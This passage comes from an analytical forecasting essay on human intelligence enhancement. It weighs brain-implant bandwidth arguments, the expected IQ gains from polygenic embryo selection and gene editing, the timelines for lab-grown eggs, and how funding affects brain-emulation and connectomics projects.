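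Forecasters can defend very different rates because recording methods differ. The microscope recordings of about a million mouse neurons are far above the 2011 trend, but that method cannot yet be used in a person walking around with an implant. A forecaster who includes those experiments will get an early date for recording a million neurons, but that date will apply to mice.

### Why the number of channels may mislead

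More channels don't reliably improve performance. On the 133rd day after his surgery, Arbaugh set a personal record of 9.51 bits per second with only about 15% of his electrodes, or roughly 150, working, according to ElonX's *How does Neuralink measure the performance of its interface?*. Neighbouring neurons in the motor cortex often carry overlapping information, so after the first hundred or so, each extra neuron may do little to improve the software's estimate of the intended hand movement.

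Better software can raise performance without new hardware. Neuralink trained a decoding model on one participant's recordings and transferred it to another, leaving 99% of its parameters unchanged. The News International reports that the transferred model outperformed the second participant's existing decoder.

Precision's co-founder Benjamin Rapoport goes further, arguing in Precision Neuroscience (2026) that recording a million neurons is really a "data milestone", which a company can reach by combining recordings from many patients and brain regions. His company benefits from that definition, since its device has about a thousand channels. Combined recordings can be used to train software on what speech usually looks like in the brain, but detecting what one person is thinking now requires the device in her own head to pick up the relevant signals.

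Even a measured data rate can mislead. Paradromics' *Clinical Study* advertises over 200 bits per second, measured over the ten months after implantation. The company ran those tests in sheep, by playing sounds and checking how well the recordings identified them. Its first long-term human participant received her implant only in June 2026. The tests show how much information the device can carry out of a brain that is hearing sounds. They don't show how fast a person could send messages, which also requires deciding what to say.

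### The argument that more bandwidth means more intelligence

Supporters of enhancement usually expect it to come from a faster connection to computers. Their argument needs all of these premises:

1. People exchange information with computers slowly, especially when sending it.
2. The delay comes from the body, because fingers and mouths are slower than thought.
3. An implant can avoid the delay by reading thoughts directly.
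4. With a fast enough connection, a computer could do part of a person's thinking while she thinks.
5. A person who thinks with a computer in this way is more intelligent than one who uses the same computer through a screen.

The first premise is fairly safe, and implants have partly confirmed the third. Kazinform reports that participants start by trying to move a hand, but after a few minutes many think only about where the cursor should go. So an adult brain can learn to use a new output. But so far these outputs have mostly been no better than healthy people's hands and voices.

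In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025), Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister challenge the second premise. They estimated how fast people express information in many kinds of skilled behaviour and repeatedly got about 10 bits per second. For example, a fast typist writes 120 words per minute, or about ten characters per second. English text carries roughly one bit per character, because context makes most letters easy to guess, so the typist produces about 10 bits per second. By the same calculation, 75 words per minute is about 6 bits per second, and conversation at 140 words per minute is about 12.

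Finger speed might still limit the typist. Memory contests are a better test, because competitors take information in against the clock and have plenty of time to report it. A champion can memorise a shuffled deck of cards in about 13 seconds. There are 52! possible orders, so one order contains log₂(52!), or about 226 bits, which makes the champion's rate about 17 bits per second. Hand speed can't account for such a low rate. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk would communicate through an implant at about 10 bits per second too, and suggest that a telephone would work just as well.

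In *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second* (2025), Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski object that the estimate of 10 bits per second leaves out the fast, largely unconscious control of the body, such as keeping one's balance. That is a good reason to expect implants to carry more than 10 bits per second when they control a robotic arm with many joints. It is much weaker support for the claim that implants could speed up reasoning, which the bandwidth argument depends on.

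If Zheng and Meister are roughly right, Neuralink's best cursor users have already reached the limit. Their scores come from clicking on squares in a grid. Picking one square out of 1,000 conveys about 10 bits, so one correct click per second gives about 10 bits per second. More electrodes could make the clicks more accurate, but the user would still have to choose each square.

Bostrom doubts the later premises. He argues that the eyes already take in data faster than the rest of the brain can process it, and that a computer outside the body offers most of the benefits of an implant. His point about the eyes applies to incoming data, and Zheng and Meister's applies to deliberate output. If both are right, a faster connection would improve little in either direction.

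Other sceptics doubt that implants can improve adult brains much. Many of the genes that influence intelligence act while the brain is developing, and adults would get an implant after that. The objection is plausible but doesn't rule out every kind of gain. Adults learn to read music or do algebra long after their brains have formed, and nobody has tested whether an implant could help them learn something they couldn't learn through training alone.

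### Writing to the brain and merging with AI

Some supporters accept that reading out thoughts faster won't be enough and hope to write information into the brain as well. Neuralink's Blindsight would use a camera and electrodes in the visual cortex to make blind people see points of light. The company expects coarse images at first, but the Financial Express describes a possible later version that would give sharper vision than the natural eye and let people see infrared or radar. Seeing infrared would be a new ability, but by itself it wouldn't make someone more intelligent, just as night-vision goggles don't.

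A more radical idea is to add living cells. On 17 November 2026 Neuralink received a US patent for neurons that technicians would grow outside the body and lay on the cortex, according to Inside BCI's *Neuralink is granted a US patent on a brain interface* (2026). The neurons would grow into the brain, and the device would read them with a camera or electrodes and stimulate them with light. This might reach many more cells without pushing wires into the tissue. But a patent isn't evidence that the method works in people. The idea is also probably more than five years old, because the patent names two inventors who founded another company in 2021. Even if the cells connect, researchers would still have to learn which signals to send. They know roughly where to stimulate the visual cortex to make someone see a point of light, but they don't know how to give someone an understanding of calculus.

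The remaining reply is that AI will supply the extra intelligence. In *The Merge*, Vance describes a hope in Silicon Valley that human and artificial intelligence will become one. Paradromics says its platform will eventually "power direct AI interaction". Contrary Research reports that Neuralink plans to explore voluntary implants for enhancement once the technology has proved consistently safe.

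Supporters can argue that the 10-bit limit need not stop a person working with an AI system from achieving a lot, because approving a plan takes very few bits and the AI can then work on it for hours. But the same is true if the person approves the plan by tapping a phone. El Español reports that Neuralink's engineers have built a feature that lets a user call up an AI agent by thought. This is valuable to someone who can't move or speak, but anyone else can reach the same agent with a tap.

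An implant would have to improve on using an AI system through ordinary screens and microphones. It might, for example, let the system detect the user's confusion before she was aware of it, or supply a forgotten fact when she needed it. Researchers could test this by giving two groups of healthy people the same AI system, one through implants and the other through screens and microphones, and comparing how well they solve unfamiliar problems. If the implant group did better, the difference would measure what the implants add. Without the second group, the experiment might only measure how good the AI system is.

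Researchers can test part of the bandwidth argument without surgery. If faster communication with an AI system makes people better at solving problems, those who type or dictate to it twice as fast should do at least somewhat better than otherwise similar people. Finding no benefit would make an advantage at much higher speeds less plausible, but would not rule it out.

Until someone runs such experiments, forecasters can agree about the devices and still disagree widely about enhancement. Suppose two forecasters both see a 50% chance of a convincing demonstration by 2050 if implants can raise intelligence. One thinks there is an 80% chance that implants can do this at all, and the other thinks there is a 10% chance. Their probabilities of a demonstration by 2050 are then 40% and 5%. Doubling the pace of trials might bring both forecasts forward by years, but the second forecaster's probability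 would never rise above 10%. Most of the spread in forecasts of enhancement through implants comes from disagreement about whether it is possible.

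## Biological enhancement: measurable gains and the time a generation takes

Biological enhancement has better evidence behind it than enhancement through implants. Brothers and sisters differ in intelligence partly because they inherited different variants of the same genes, so parents who choose the embryo with the more favourable variants should, on average, have a slightly more intelligent child. Geneticists can estimate the size of this gain before the child is born. But the child then needs about twenty years to grow up, so embryo-based methods have a minimum delay that brain-computer interfaces and brain emulation lack.

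### How far each method has got

| Method | What it would do | Position at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing among embryos | Use a polygenic score to pick one embryo from a round of IVF | On sale in some countries, but not standard care |
| Repeated selection | Breed several generations of embryos in the laboratory before one is born | Impossible until researchers can grow human eggs and sperm |
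| Editing many genes | Change tens or hundreds of variants in one embryo | Not yet feasible |
| Treating adults | Change genes or brain chemistry after the brain has formed | No treatment known to raise intelligence much |

Only the first of these has customers. According to UC Davis, the Wall Street Journal reported in August 2025 that parents were paying up to $50,000 for services that include ranking embryos by predicted IQ. *Ethical and social implications of implementing polygenic embryo screening into clinical care*, a 2026 review, notes warnings from professional societies that polygenic screening is not ready for clinics. *Foretelling the Future*, a 2025 review, calls the screening experimental and points out that most of the data come from modelling, not clinical outcomes.

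Polygenic screening has no adult outcomes yet. *Heritable polygenic editing* (Visscher, Gyngell and colleagues, 2025) names the first child born after such screening as Aurea and places her birth after 2018, so she is eight at most.

### The formula for the gain

Suppose a couple has *n* embryos and picks the one with the highest score. Their expected gain, compared with picking at random, is:

gain = *E*(*n*) × *S*

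*S* is the standard deviation of the score among the couple's own embryos, in IQ points. *E*(*n*) is how many standard deviations above the mean the best of *n* random draws from a bell curve falls, on average. It is 0.56 for two draws, 1.16 for five and 1.54 for ten.

The spread depends on how well the score predicts IQ. Geneticists measure this by *R*², the share of the variation in a population that the score explains. Test makers scale IQ so that its standard deviation is 15. Only about half of the genetic variation in a population occurs among children of the same parents, and the rest lies between families, where a couple can't make use of it. So:

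*S* = 15 × √(*R*²/2)

If the score explains 5% of the variance, *S* is 15 × √0.025, or 2.37 points. With ten embryos, the gain is 1.54 × 2.37, or about 3.7 points. If the score explains 20%, *S* doubles to 4.74 and the gain is about 7.3 points.

*Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2014) assumes a spread of 7.5 points, which gives a gain of about 11.5 points from selecting the best of ten embryos. By the formula above, a spread that large requires a score that explains half of the variance, and no existing score explains nearly that much.

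| Embryos | Score explains 5% | Score explains 20% | Score explains 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 | 2.7 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 2.8 | 5.5 | 8.7 |
| 10 | 3.7 | 7.3 | 11.5 |
| 100 | 5.9 | 11.9 | 18.8 |
| 1,000 | 7.7 | 15.4 | 24.3 |

Extra embryos soon stop helping much, because each new one helps only if it scores higher than all the others. Raising the score from 5% to 20% helps a couple with ten embryos as much as several hundred more embryos would. A typical round of IVF yields about five embryos that a laboratory can test, so the second row is the realistic one for most couples today. Even that row slightly overstates the gain, since the best embryo may fail to implant and the couple would then have to use the next one.

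### Estimates from 2019 to the newest score

Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019), in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, tested this kind of model on embryos they simulated by randomly pairing the genomes of 919 young Greek men as if they were couples. The best polygenic score for IQ they could build from published data explained 4.3% of the variance in IQ among these men. Choosing the highest-scoring embryo out of ten gained about 3 IQ points, and choosing it out of five gained about 2.5.

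They also estimated that 1,000 embryos would give only about 1.7 times the gain from ten. They used a simple approximation, and the exact values of *E*(*n*) give 2.1 times, as in the table. Their conclusion still holds, because a hundredfold increase in embryos only about doubles the gain.

Herasight, a company that ranks embryos for parents, has since built a stronger score. Its researchers tested it on 4,642 pairs of siblings from UK Biobank, a large British health study. The score explained 16.4% of the variation in results on a short reasoning test when the researchers ignored family membership. The association was about 12% weaker when they compared siblings with each other, which is the relevant comparison for choosing among embryos. Putting that weaker association into the formula gives a gain of 5.8 points from choosing among ten embryos.

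The company reports a larger effect after correcting for random error in the test scores. UK Biobank's test has 13 questions and takes a few minutes, and people who take it twice often get different scores. This error makes any real association look weaker. With the correction, and after adding data from American children, Herasight puts the correlation between its score and underlying ability at about 0.45 within families. The square of 0.45 is roughly 20%, so the formula gives the 7.3 points in the table.

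Before this score appeared, the geneticist Sasha Gusev had argued that no score could do so well. His *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* cites a large sibling study in which common variants explained only 14% of the variation in IQ scores. A score built from common variants can't explain more than they do, however many people researchers test. He therefore put the maximum gain from choosing among ten embryos at about 6 points, and expected about 3.5 with the best public score of the time. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, an analysis based on 2016–2017 technology, had put the maximum at 9 points because it used studies of unrelated people, in which common variants explained at least 33%. The effects of family upbringing can be confused with the effects of genes in such studies, so Gusev's use of sibling data is better.

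Herasight's uncorrected estimate of 5.8 points is just below Gusev's ceiling, and its corrected estimate of 7.3 points is above it. Much of the disagreement is therefore about measurement error. The correction makes sense in principle, because selection would change a child's ability, not her luck on a 13-question test. But anyone who corrects the score should also correct the ceiling, which would then rise above 7.3 points. If the company has overestimated the error in the test, both corrected numbers are too high.

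A more serious reason for caution is that outsiders can't reproduce the headline figure, because Herasight withheld the details of how it built the score, citing commercial reasons. One of the three scientists who reviewed the work recommended rejecting it over the missing details. The company did run the same tests on a score made from published data, so others can check its comparison of siblings but not the strength of its own score.

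### What a few points would amount to

Gusev notes that when a person retakes an IQ test after 30 days, the two scores differ by 8 points on average. Polyakov (2026), in *Want a tall, smart child*, argues that the benefits of embryo tests are likely to be minimal and the risks real. This is a fair description for a single couple.

Karavani and colleagues estimated the IQ of a selected child under favourable assumptions, with ten embryos to choose from and a score that explains 15% of the variance in IQ. If the parents are average, there is a 95% chance that the child's IQ will be between 88 and 125. Without selection the range would be 73 to 127, though part of the narrowing comes from assuming that the score and the parents' IQ results together capture all genetic effects on IQ. The selected child would still have about a one-in-four chance of scoring below the population average.

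They also looked at 28 real families with about ten grown children each, and used a height score to predict which child was the tallest. Science News' *Why screening DNA for ‘designer babies’ probably won’t work* reports that the prediction was right in only seven families, and that in five the predicted child was shorter than the family's average. The height score explained about 24% of the variance in height, more than any current score explains for intelligence.

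Luck makes the gain for any one couple uncertain, but it averages out across a population. If every child in a country came from the best of ten embryos, ranked with a score that explains 20% of the variance in IQ, the average would rise by 7.3 points. The share of people with an IQ above 145 would more than triple, from about 1 in 740 to about 1 in 215, though no individual would be beyond the range of people alive today. (This assumes a bell curve and allows for the slightly narrower spread after selection.) So a forecaster could reasonably say that embryo selection matters only once it is widely used, which would require couples who can conceive without IVF to choose it anyway.

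### Ancestry and side effects

These gains apply to families like those in the studies. Scientific American's *The Myth of the Designer Baby* points out that researchers have worked almost exclusively with people of Western European ancestry. Most variants in a polygenic score are markers, which predict a trait only because people tend to inherit them with a nearby variant that affects it. How often the two are inherited together differs between populations, so a score is less accurate for people whose ancestry differs from that of the people studied.

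It is unclear how much of its effect a score loses in other populations. Herasight found that its score kept 66% of its effect among African American children and 59% among East Asian American children, though there were only 136 children in the second group. The expected gain shrinks in the same proportion, so 7.3 points would become about 4.8 for African Americans. A widely used score for years of education does much worse. According to UC Davis, it explains about 15% of the variance among unrelated white Americans, about 5% among siblings and almost none among people of colour. Larger studies in other populations could fix much of this, and would give forecasters a trend to watch.

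Selecting for one trait can also change others, because most genetic variants affect several traits. Gusev calculates that choosing the best of ten embryos for education could multiply the risk of bipolar disorder by about 1.4, for example from 1% to 1.4%. Herasight looked for similar problems by comparing its score with 20 psychological measures in American children. Children with higher scores had fewer symptoms of attention disorders and psychosis, and no more signs of autism. These results are somewhat reassuring, but the children were only nine or ten, and bipolar disorder usually appears later. The study also compared unrelated children, not siblings.

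Gusev describes a puzzling UK Biobank study in which the variants that raised a person's own IQ tended to go with a lower IQ in that person's children when the children did not inherit them. He doesn't believe the genes work in opposite directions, and takes the result as a sign of some unknown bias in the data. If he is right, existing scores contain errors that will become clear only when researchers can test the children.

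### Repeated selection and laboratory-grown eggs

More embryos or better scores improve a single choice. Repeated selection, which Bostrom discussed as iterated embryo selection, would add up many choices. Carl Shulman first described its current form in 2009, according to *Iterated embryo selection*, an online reference entry. A laboratory would go through these steps:

1. Read the DNA of a batch of embryos and pick those with the highest scores.
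2. Take stem cells from them and turn these into eggs and sperm.
3. Combine the eggs and sperm to make a new batch of embryos.
4. Repeat the cycle, and finally transfer one embryo to a mother.

If each round gained 7.3 points, five rounds would gain about 36. With a score that explains only 5%, five rounds would gain about 18. The real gains would probably be smaller, because each round uses up some of the variation that the next one needs, and each mixing of DNA separates some markers from the variants they stand for. The laboratory would also have to start with embryos from several couples, since repeatedly crossing brothers with sisters would bring harmful variants together.

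Shulman and Bostrom think selection alone might have significant but probably not drastic effects over 50 years, while adding eggs and sperm grown from stem cells (in vitro gametogenesis) could make very large changes possible. Their first claim holds up fairly well against the newest scores. The second depends on in vitro gametogenesis, which researchers have achieved in mice but not yet in a usable form in people.

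Few dated estimates exist for people. By May 2025, someone who works on heritable gene editing had written in a discussion at the Connected Ideas Project, an online newsletter, that the technology was still 10 to 20 years off, which would mean 2035 to 2045. This is one person's view, and it is unclear whether they meant the first healthy baby or routine use in clinics.

In September 2025 Shoukhrat Mitalipov's team at Oregon Health & Science University announced a partial success by another route. They moved the nuclei of skin cells into donated eggs whose own nuclei they had removed, then made each egg discard half of its chromosomes. This produced 82 eggs that they could fertilise. Only about 9% developed for six days, and the chromosomes were abnormal. The team expected to need at least another decade before a clinical trial, which puts it in 2035 at the earliest and agrees with the early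 end of the other estimate. The method uses up a donated egg for every egg it makes, so it might help an infertile couple have a child without making it any easier to produce hundreds of embryos.

With a reliable supply of eggs, a couple could choose from 100 embryos instead of ten, which would raise the gain from 7.3 points to 11.9, according to the table. They could do this as soon as clinics offered the eggs. The supply would also help with repeated selection, but that needs much more, because the laboratory has to make healthy eggs and sperm from embryos that were themselves made from laboratory-grown cells, and do so several times. Nobody would see a living person until the last round, whereas animal breeders see how each generation turns out as it grows up. A mistake in the first round could therefore pass through all the others.

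### Editing many genes

Editing an embryo, unlike selecting one, could add favourable variants that neither parent carries. *How to Make Superbabies*, an essay in favour of going beyond selection, calculates a gain of 10.5 points from selecting among 100 embryos and only 11.5 from selecting among 200, and concludes that further progress needs a better technique.

Visscher and colleagues think editing tens or hundreds of disease-causing variants might become technically possible around 2055. They base this on how fast the tools have improved since scientists first reported editing genes with CRISPR in 2012, and on the growing size of genetic studies. They say it is highly uncertain whether such editing will ever be practical or desirable. A commentary carried by Medical Brief gives a similar estimate of "some decades" for precise editing at scale. Herasight's Jonathan Anomaly said it "may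 be quite a few years away", according to SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease*, though his company sells embryo tests, which are an alternative to editing.

In a model by Visscher and colleagues, editing ten variants cuts the lifetime risk of coronary artery disease from 6% to 0.1%. Editing five lowers "bad" cholesterol by about five standard deviations, because some variants are strongly protective but very rare. They did not model intelligence, though they consider it a conceivable target.

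Raising intelligence would probably take far more edits. The typical variant behind a complex trait has an effect of less than 1% of a standard deviation (0.15 IQ points). Changing both copies of such a variant would add at most 0.3 points, so ten edits would add at most 3 points and a hundred at most 30. Some variants will have larger effects, but the cholesterol result is not a sound basis for forecasting gains in intelligence.

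Editing also requires knowing which variants cause a trait. Selection can rely on markers, because embryos inherit DNA in long stretches and an embryo with the marker usually has the nearby causal variant too. Editing only the marker would not change the trait. If half of the edited variants turn out to be markers, half of the predicted gain is lost, and those edits may still have other effects. Current tools also sometimes cut DNA in the wrong place, and each additional edit increases that risk.

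*Human embryo editing against disease is unsafe and unproven* (2025), a reply Nature published on the same day as the printed article, objects that the technology carries considerable risk for uncertain benefit. *Briefly Noted*, in Biopolitical Times, attacks the proposal on ethical grounds and notes that many countries prohibit it. A forecaster can accept both objections and still expect the technique to exist by 2055. The objections are reasons to predict a later date for the first child born using it, or to assign a higher probability that no such child is ever born.

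### Beyond the observed human range

The very large gains that Bostrom hoped for require either repeated selection or extensive editing. Predictions for both add up the effects of individual genetic variants, which geneticists estimate in people whose intelligence lies within the normal range. Nobody has tested whether the effects would still add up in a person with far more favourable variants than anyone has ever had.

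There is some evidence that effects do add up. Visscher and colleagues report that most genetic variation in human studies and breeding experiments is additive. Karavani and colleagues mention an exceptionally tall professional basketball player whose height score was more than four standard deviations above average, so the score is at least correct in direction that far from the average.

The evidence against is mostly indirect. Variants with large effects tend to be rare, which suggests that natural selection has been removing them, and Visscher and colleagues infer that very large changes would probably do harm on average. In their model, a big change in a trait that evolution has held near a middle value can greatly reduce health or fertility. They also think it is very hard to predict how a new combination of variants would affect a developing fetus. They suggest, among other options,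 editing only towards combinations that some living people probably already have. That would be safer, but it would limit gains in intelligence to the level of the most gifted people today.

A forecast of superintelligence by breeding depends entirely on this extrapolation, while a forecast of a 7-point gain doesn't need it. The probability of "never" should therefore differ greatly between the two forecasts, even if both use the same date for laboratory-grown eggs.

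### The earliest date for an enhanced adult

For every embryo-based method, the earliest date for an enhanced adult is the date when the method works, plus the time for any rounds of laboratory selection, a pregnancy and a childhood. The table below adds these up. It allows for five rounds of repeated selection at six months each, which is optimistic, and no time for safety testing.

| Method | Method works | Child born | Child is 20 | Child is 28 |
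|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing among embryos | Now, with conception in 2027 | 2028 | 2048 | 2056 |
| Five rounds of selection | 2035 to 2045 | 2038 to 2048 | 2058 to 2068 | 2066 to 2076 |
| Editing many genes | About 2055 | 2056 | 2076 | 2084 |

A child conceived next year could therefore do adult work in the late 2040s at the earliest, and would start a research career in the 2050s. Children already born after selection for intelligence would reach these stages only a few years sooner. A forecast that gives this method a sizeable chance of producing enhanced adults by 2040 contains an arithmetic mistake.

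Laboratory-grown eggs would shorten five generations of breeding from over a century to two and a half years, if each laboratory round took six months. Cutting each round to three months would save only another 15 months, while the resulting child would still take 20 years to grow up.

For embryo-based methods, the probability stays at zero until the mid-2040s, whatever happens in the laboratory. Implants and emulation have no such floor. A surprising discovery could in principle bring either forward to almost any year, and Sandberg's model gave emulation a small chance even before 2040.

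The late side of the forecasts has no comparable limit. Laboratory-grown eggs might take until 2070, or never be safe enough. Doctors might also want to see the first children grow up before offering repeated selection to everyone. If the first child were born in 2038 and doctors waited until she was 20, the next group would reach adulthood in the late 2070s. Each such delay can add a generation, which gives the forecasts a long late tail.

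Researchers could look for a gain before the selected children grow up, by testing them in childhood. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 7.3 points, they would need about 66 selected children and as many similar unselected ones. For a gain of 3.7 points, they would need about 260 in each group. If companies kept track of the families, researchers could have results in the late 2030s. But genes explain less of the variation in intelligence at age ten than in adulthood, so an early result might underestimate the final gain.

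Treatments for adults would avoid the wait for a new generation to grow up, since a drug or an edit to the cells of a living brain could work within months. Doctors already use gene editing to treat sickle cell disease, which involves a single gene and blood cells that they can take out and put back. Visscher and colleagues consider it unknown whether such treatments will ever work for traits that depend on very many genes, particularly in tissue as hard to reach as the brain. Treatments for adults, like implants, would also come after many of the relevant genes have had their effect. Gusev points out that education is still the best-supported way to raise adult intelligence. A forecaster may give biological enhancement some chance of arriving before the mid-2040s, but only through adult treatments that nobody has yet invented.

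## Funding and technical breakthroughs

More funding can speed up biological enhancement only so much, because it cannot make children grow up sooner. Brain-computer interfaces and brain emulation also involve waiting that money cannot shorten, along with work that more machines and staff would speed up. A funding announcement should therefore change a forecast only if a shortage of machines and staff is delaying the project.

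### What extra machines can shorten

Suppose *n* machines can share work that would take one machine *P* years, and the project also has *S* years of steps that must follow one another. If the machines share the work perfectly, the project takes:

*T* = *S* + *P*/*n*

Buying machines shrinks *P*/*n* towards zero but leaves *S* unchanged.

One author, working with an AI system, estimated in 2026 that scanning a whole human brain in one year would take about 16,000 light microscopes. Manufacturers currently build a few hundred research microscopes of this general type per year. A three-month scan would take about four times as many microscopes. Chemically preparing the tissue would take several weeks however many microscopes were used, and the table allows four weeks for it.

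| Microscopes | Imaging | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 48 months | 49 months |
| 16,000 | 12 months | 13 months |
| 64,000 | 3 months | 4 months |
| 192,000 | 1 month | 2 months |

The same author estimated that the parts for 16,000 microscopes would cost $1 billion to $2 billion. At that price, going from 4,000 microscopes to 16,000 costs about $0.75 billion to $1.5 billion and saves three years. Going from 64,000 to 192,000 costs another $8 billion to $16 billion and saves two months. These rough estimates could be far off, but any project with a fixed delay will have similarly diminishing returns.

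The scan would also come late in the project. It destroys the brain, so a team that forgot to label an important molecule could not go back for it. Researchers would want to practise on mice first, and they would need the results of each trial to plan the next. Schons describes emulation as a pipeline with dozens of steps that depend on earlier ones. For example, researchers from Harvard, Janelia and Google took five years and hundreds of attempts to record both activity and structure from one zebrafish larva. They had to film the living fish's neurons before slicing its brain, so a second laboratory could not have saved time by slicing in parallel. The data have cost over $10 million.

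Even work that looks easy to divide can be sped up only so far. To map the nervous system of a male fruit fly, a team cut it into 66 pieces and imaged them with seven electron microscopes for a year, according to Innovate UK's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience*. With one microscope per piece, the imaging would have taken five to six weeks. A 67th microscope would not have helped unless the team cut the pieces smaller. Even with 66 microscopes, the map would have been finished less than a year sooner, because the software and human experts needed years to reconstruct the neurons from the images.

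Projects can also get funding before a workable method exists. Gerry Rubin, one of the fly map's senior scientists, was a student at Britain's Laboratory of Molecular Biology in 1971. He recalls in International Business Times' *Scientists Complete Second Full Map Of Fruit Fly Brain, Charting 300 Million* that the laboratory had already bought a giant computer to assemble the roundworm's wiring diagram. The researchers took about two years to realise that it was nowhere near powerful enough, so they traced the neurons by hand on photographic prints with coloured markers.

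### The Human Genome Project and the simulated brain

The Human Genome Project is the usual example of a big budget producing a result on time. In 1990 the United States and its partners planned to read the roughly 3 billion chemical letters of human DNA within 15 years. Biologists could already read short stretches, and they could divide the work by cutting the genome into fragments, sharing these among many laboratories, and joining the results where they overlapped. They spent most of the 1990s drawing rough maps and improving their machines. Then, while competing with a private company, they expanded their draft from about 10% of the genome to over 90% in roughly fifteen months from 1999.

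Henry Markram, a neuroscientist in Lausanne, started the Blue Brain Project with IBM in 2005 to simulate brain tissue on a supercomputer. In a 2009 lecture he promised a simulated human brain within ten years. The European Commission later chose his proposal for the larger Human Brain Project.

| | Human Genome Project | Human Brain Project |
|---|---|---|
| Original target | The order of the letters in human DNA | A simulated human brain |
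| Test of success | Read the same DNA again and compare | None that scientists agreed on |
| Method at the start | Worked on short pieces | Lacked a wiring map of the cortex |
| Plan | About $3 billion over 15 years | About €1 billion over 10 years |
| Outcome | About $2.7 billion (in 1991 dollars) by 2003 | About €600 million by 2023 |
| Result | About 92% of the genome | Brain atlases, software and computing services, but no simulated human brain |

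Blue Brain received roughly 20 million Swiss francs a year from the Swiss government for much of the 2010s and closed at the end of 2024. Its best-known result, published in 2015, was a detailed simulation of about 31,000 neurons in a fraction of a cubic millimetre of a young rat's cortex.

In *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations*, a Scientific American excerpt from his book, the neuroscientist Sebastian Seung credits Markram with simulating realistic neurons, each made of hundreds of electrical compartments. But nobody had a connectome of the cortex, a map of the connections between its neurons, and a faster computer could not have supplied one. Markram instead connected the neurons by a rule that treats each contact between them as a coin toss.

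Seung also objected that the project had no clear way to tell whether it was succeeding. When a team at IBM announced a simulation of a cat's brain in 2009, Markram wrote to the company calling the simulation a scam. Seung asked how anyone could know that Markram's own was better, since anybody can solve a huge number of equations and call the result a brain. Whether the promise has been kept still depends on the standard used. The Fudan team's 2024 simulation kept it five years late if only the number of neurons counts, but nobody has kept it by any standard that requires real wiring.

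The Human Brain Project was only a partial test of what €1 billion can do for simulation, because hundreds of neuroscientists protested against its direction in 2014, Markram lost control of it, and the new managers spent much of the money on tools for other researchers. Two projects are also a small sample. Still, without the missing wiring map, Markram could not have succeeded by 2019 on any plausible budget. The genome project shows that money speeds up work when a method already works on a small piece of the job, the pieces are largely independent, and workers can check each one soon after finishing it. Brain scanning increasingly meets these conditions, but working out how much detail an emulation needs does not.

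### Who is paying, and how steadily

The BRAIN Initiative of the US National Institutes of Health pays for much of the basic research behind interfaces and emulation. Its budget rose each year from $500 million in 2020 to $680 million in 2023, then fell to $402 million in 2024 and $321 million in 2025. The entire drop came from a special fund that Congress set up in 2016 with a fixed schedule of payments. The fund paid $450 million for 2023, $172 million for 2024 and $91 million for 2025. Its last scheduled payment is $195 million for 2026, so the total depends increasingly on what Congress adds each year.

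The schedule made the drop predictable, although Congress could have covered the shortfall. A forecaster who extended the growth from 2020 to 2023 would have expected about $800 million by 2025, two and a half times the actual figure.

Unsteady funding does more harm than its yearly average suggests, because teams break up and their members take their expertise with them. Schons notes that brain mapping depends on skills that take years or decades of practice to acquire. Short notice is also a problem. In The Transmitter's *Incredible shrinking grant deadlines at the BRAIN Initiative* (2026), a former recipient says of the timeline for a new funding opportunity that "a month is crazy".

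Some of this money has dated targets. Schons reports that an NIH programme begun in 2023 aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to build the infrastructure for a complete wiring diagram by 2033. Other grants that mention connectomes have broader aims. The US National Science Foundation is giving $19 million over five years to an imaging observatory led from the University of Vermont, according to NEPM's *UVM receives $19M grant to create a national neuroscience hub* (2026). Its pilot projects include work on the eyes of sharks and single-celled organisms.

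Emulation itself is a tiny field. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on it, and probably no more than 5,000 counting neighbouring areas. The source of the microscope estimate puts dedicated funding in the low tens of millions of dollars a year. One rich donor could therefore multiply the budget, which past spending trends would not predict, but the number of experienced people could not grow nearly as fast.

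Private investors have put far more into implants:

| Path | Examples of private funding | Work that money can speed up | Waiting that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain-computer interfaces | Neuralink, $650 million (June 2025); Merge Labs, about $250 million (January 2026) | Making implants, opening trials at more hospitals | Years of follow-up in each patient |
| Whole brain emulation | Mostly grants and donations | Imaging and checking connectomes | Successive tests on small animals, then mice |
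| Biological enhancement | Preventive, about $30 million (2025); Conception, about $40 million by 2023 | Laboratory work on eggs and embryos | Pregnancy and childhood |

Merge Labs, co-founded by OpenAI's Sam Altman, aims to connect to neurons with less invasive methods. Preventive is researching embryo editing, and Conception is trying to grow human eggs from stem cells. Investment in such companies shows what investors hope for, but it is weak evidence about enhancement, because Neuralink can earn a return from treating paralysed patients even if no healthy person ever becomes more intelligent.

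A larger trial can find a rare complication sooner, but following a thousand patients for one year cannot reveal a fault that first appears in the tenth year.

### Three tools that changed the price of a mouse brain

Breakthroughs can move a date further than a larger budget does, because they change how much work there is. The mouse connectome is the clearest recent case. Most of the cost estimated in Wellcome's 2023 report, *Scaling up connectomics*, was for human proofreading, at $7 billion to $21 billion and about 100,000 person-years of labour. The report recommends a complete map as a goal for the next 10 to 15 years. Asimov Press' *Barcoding Brains* summarises the projection as 15 years and $10 billion, which omits the threefold range in cost.

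Schons's figure of about $100 million for the whole job relies on three tools:

- *Expansion microscopy* makes the tissue larger. Researchers soak it in a polymer like the absorbent material in nappies, which swells and pulls the tissue's parts away from one another. A light microscope cannot separate points closer than about 200 nanometres. After a twentyfold expansion it can separate points that were originally 10 nanometres apart, enough to see the contacts between neurons without an electron microscope.
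- *Protein barcodes* give neurons different labels. Researchers inject a mix of viruses, each of which makes an infected cell produce one of 18 marker proteins. Every neuron catches a random subset, so there are 2¹⁸ − 1, or 262,143, possible labels. If software finds the same label on two nearby fragments, they probably belong to the same neuron.
- *PATHFINDER*, from Google Research, traces neurons in the images. It proposes ways of joining fragments and scores whether each result has the shape of a real neuron, which catches many mistakes that people used to correct. Schons says it cuts human proofreading by about 80 times.

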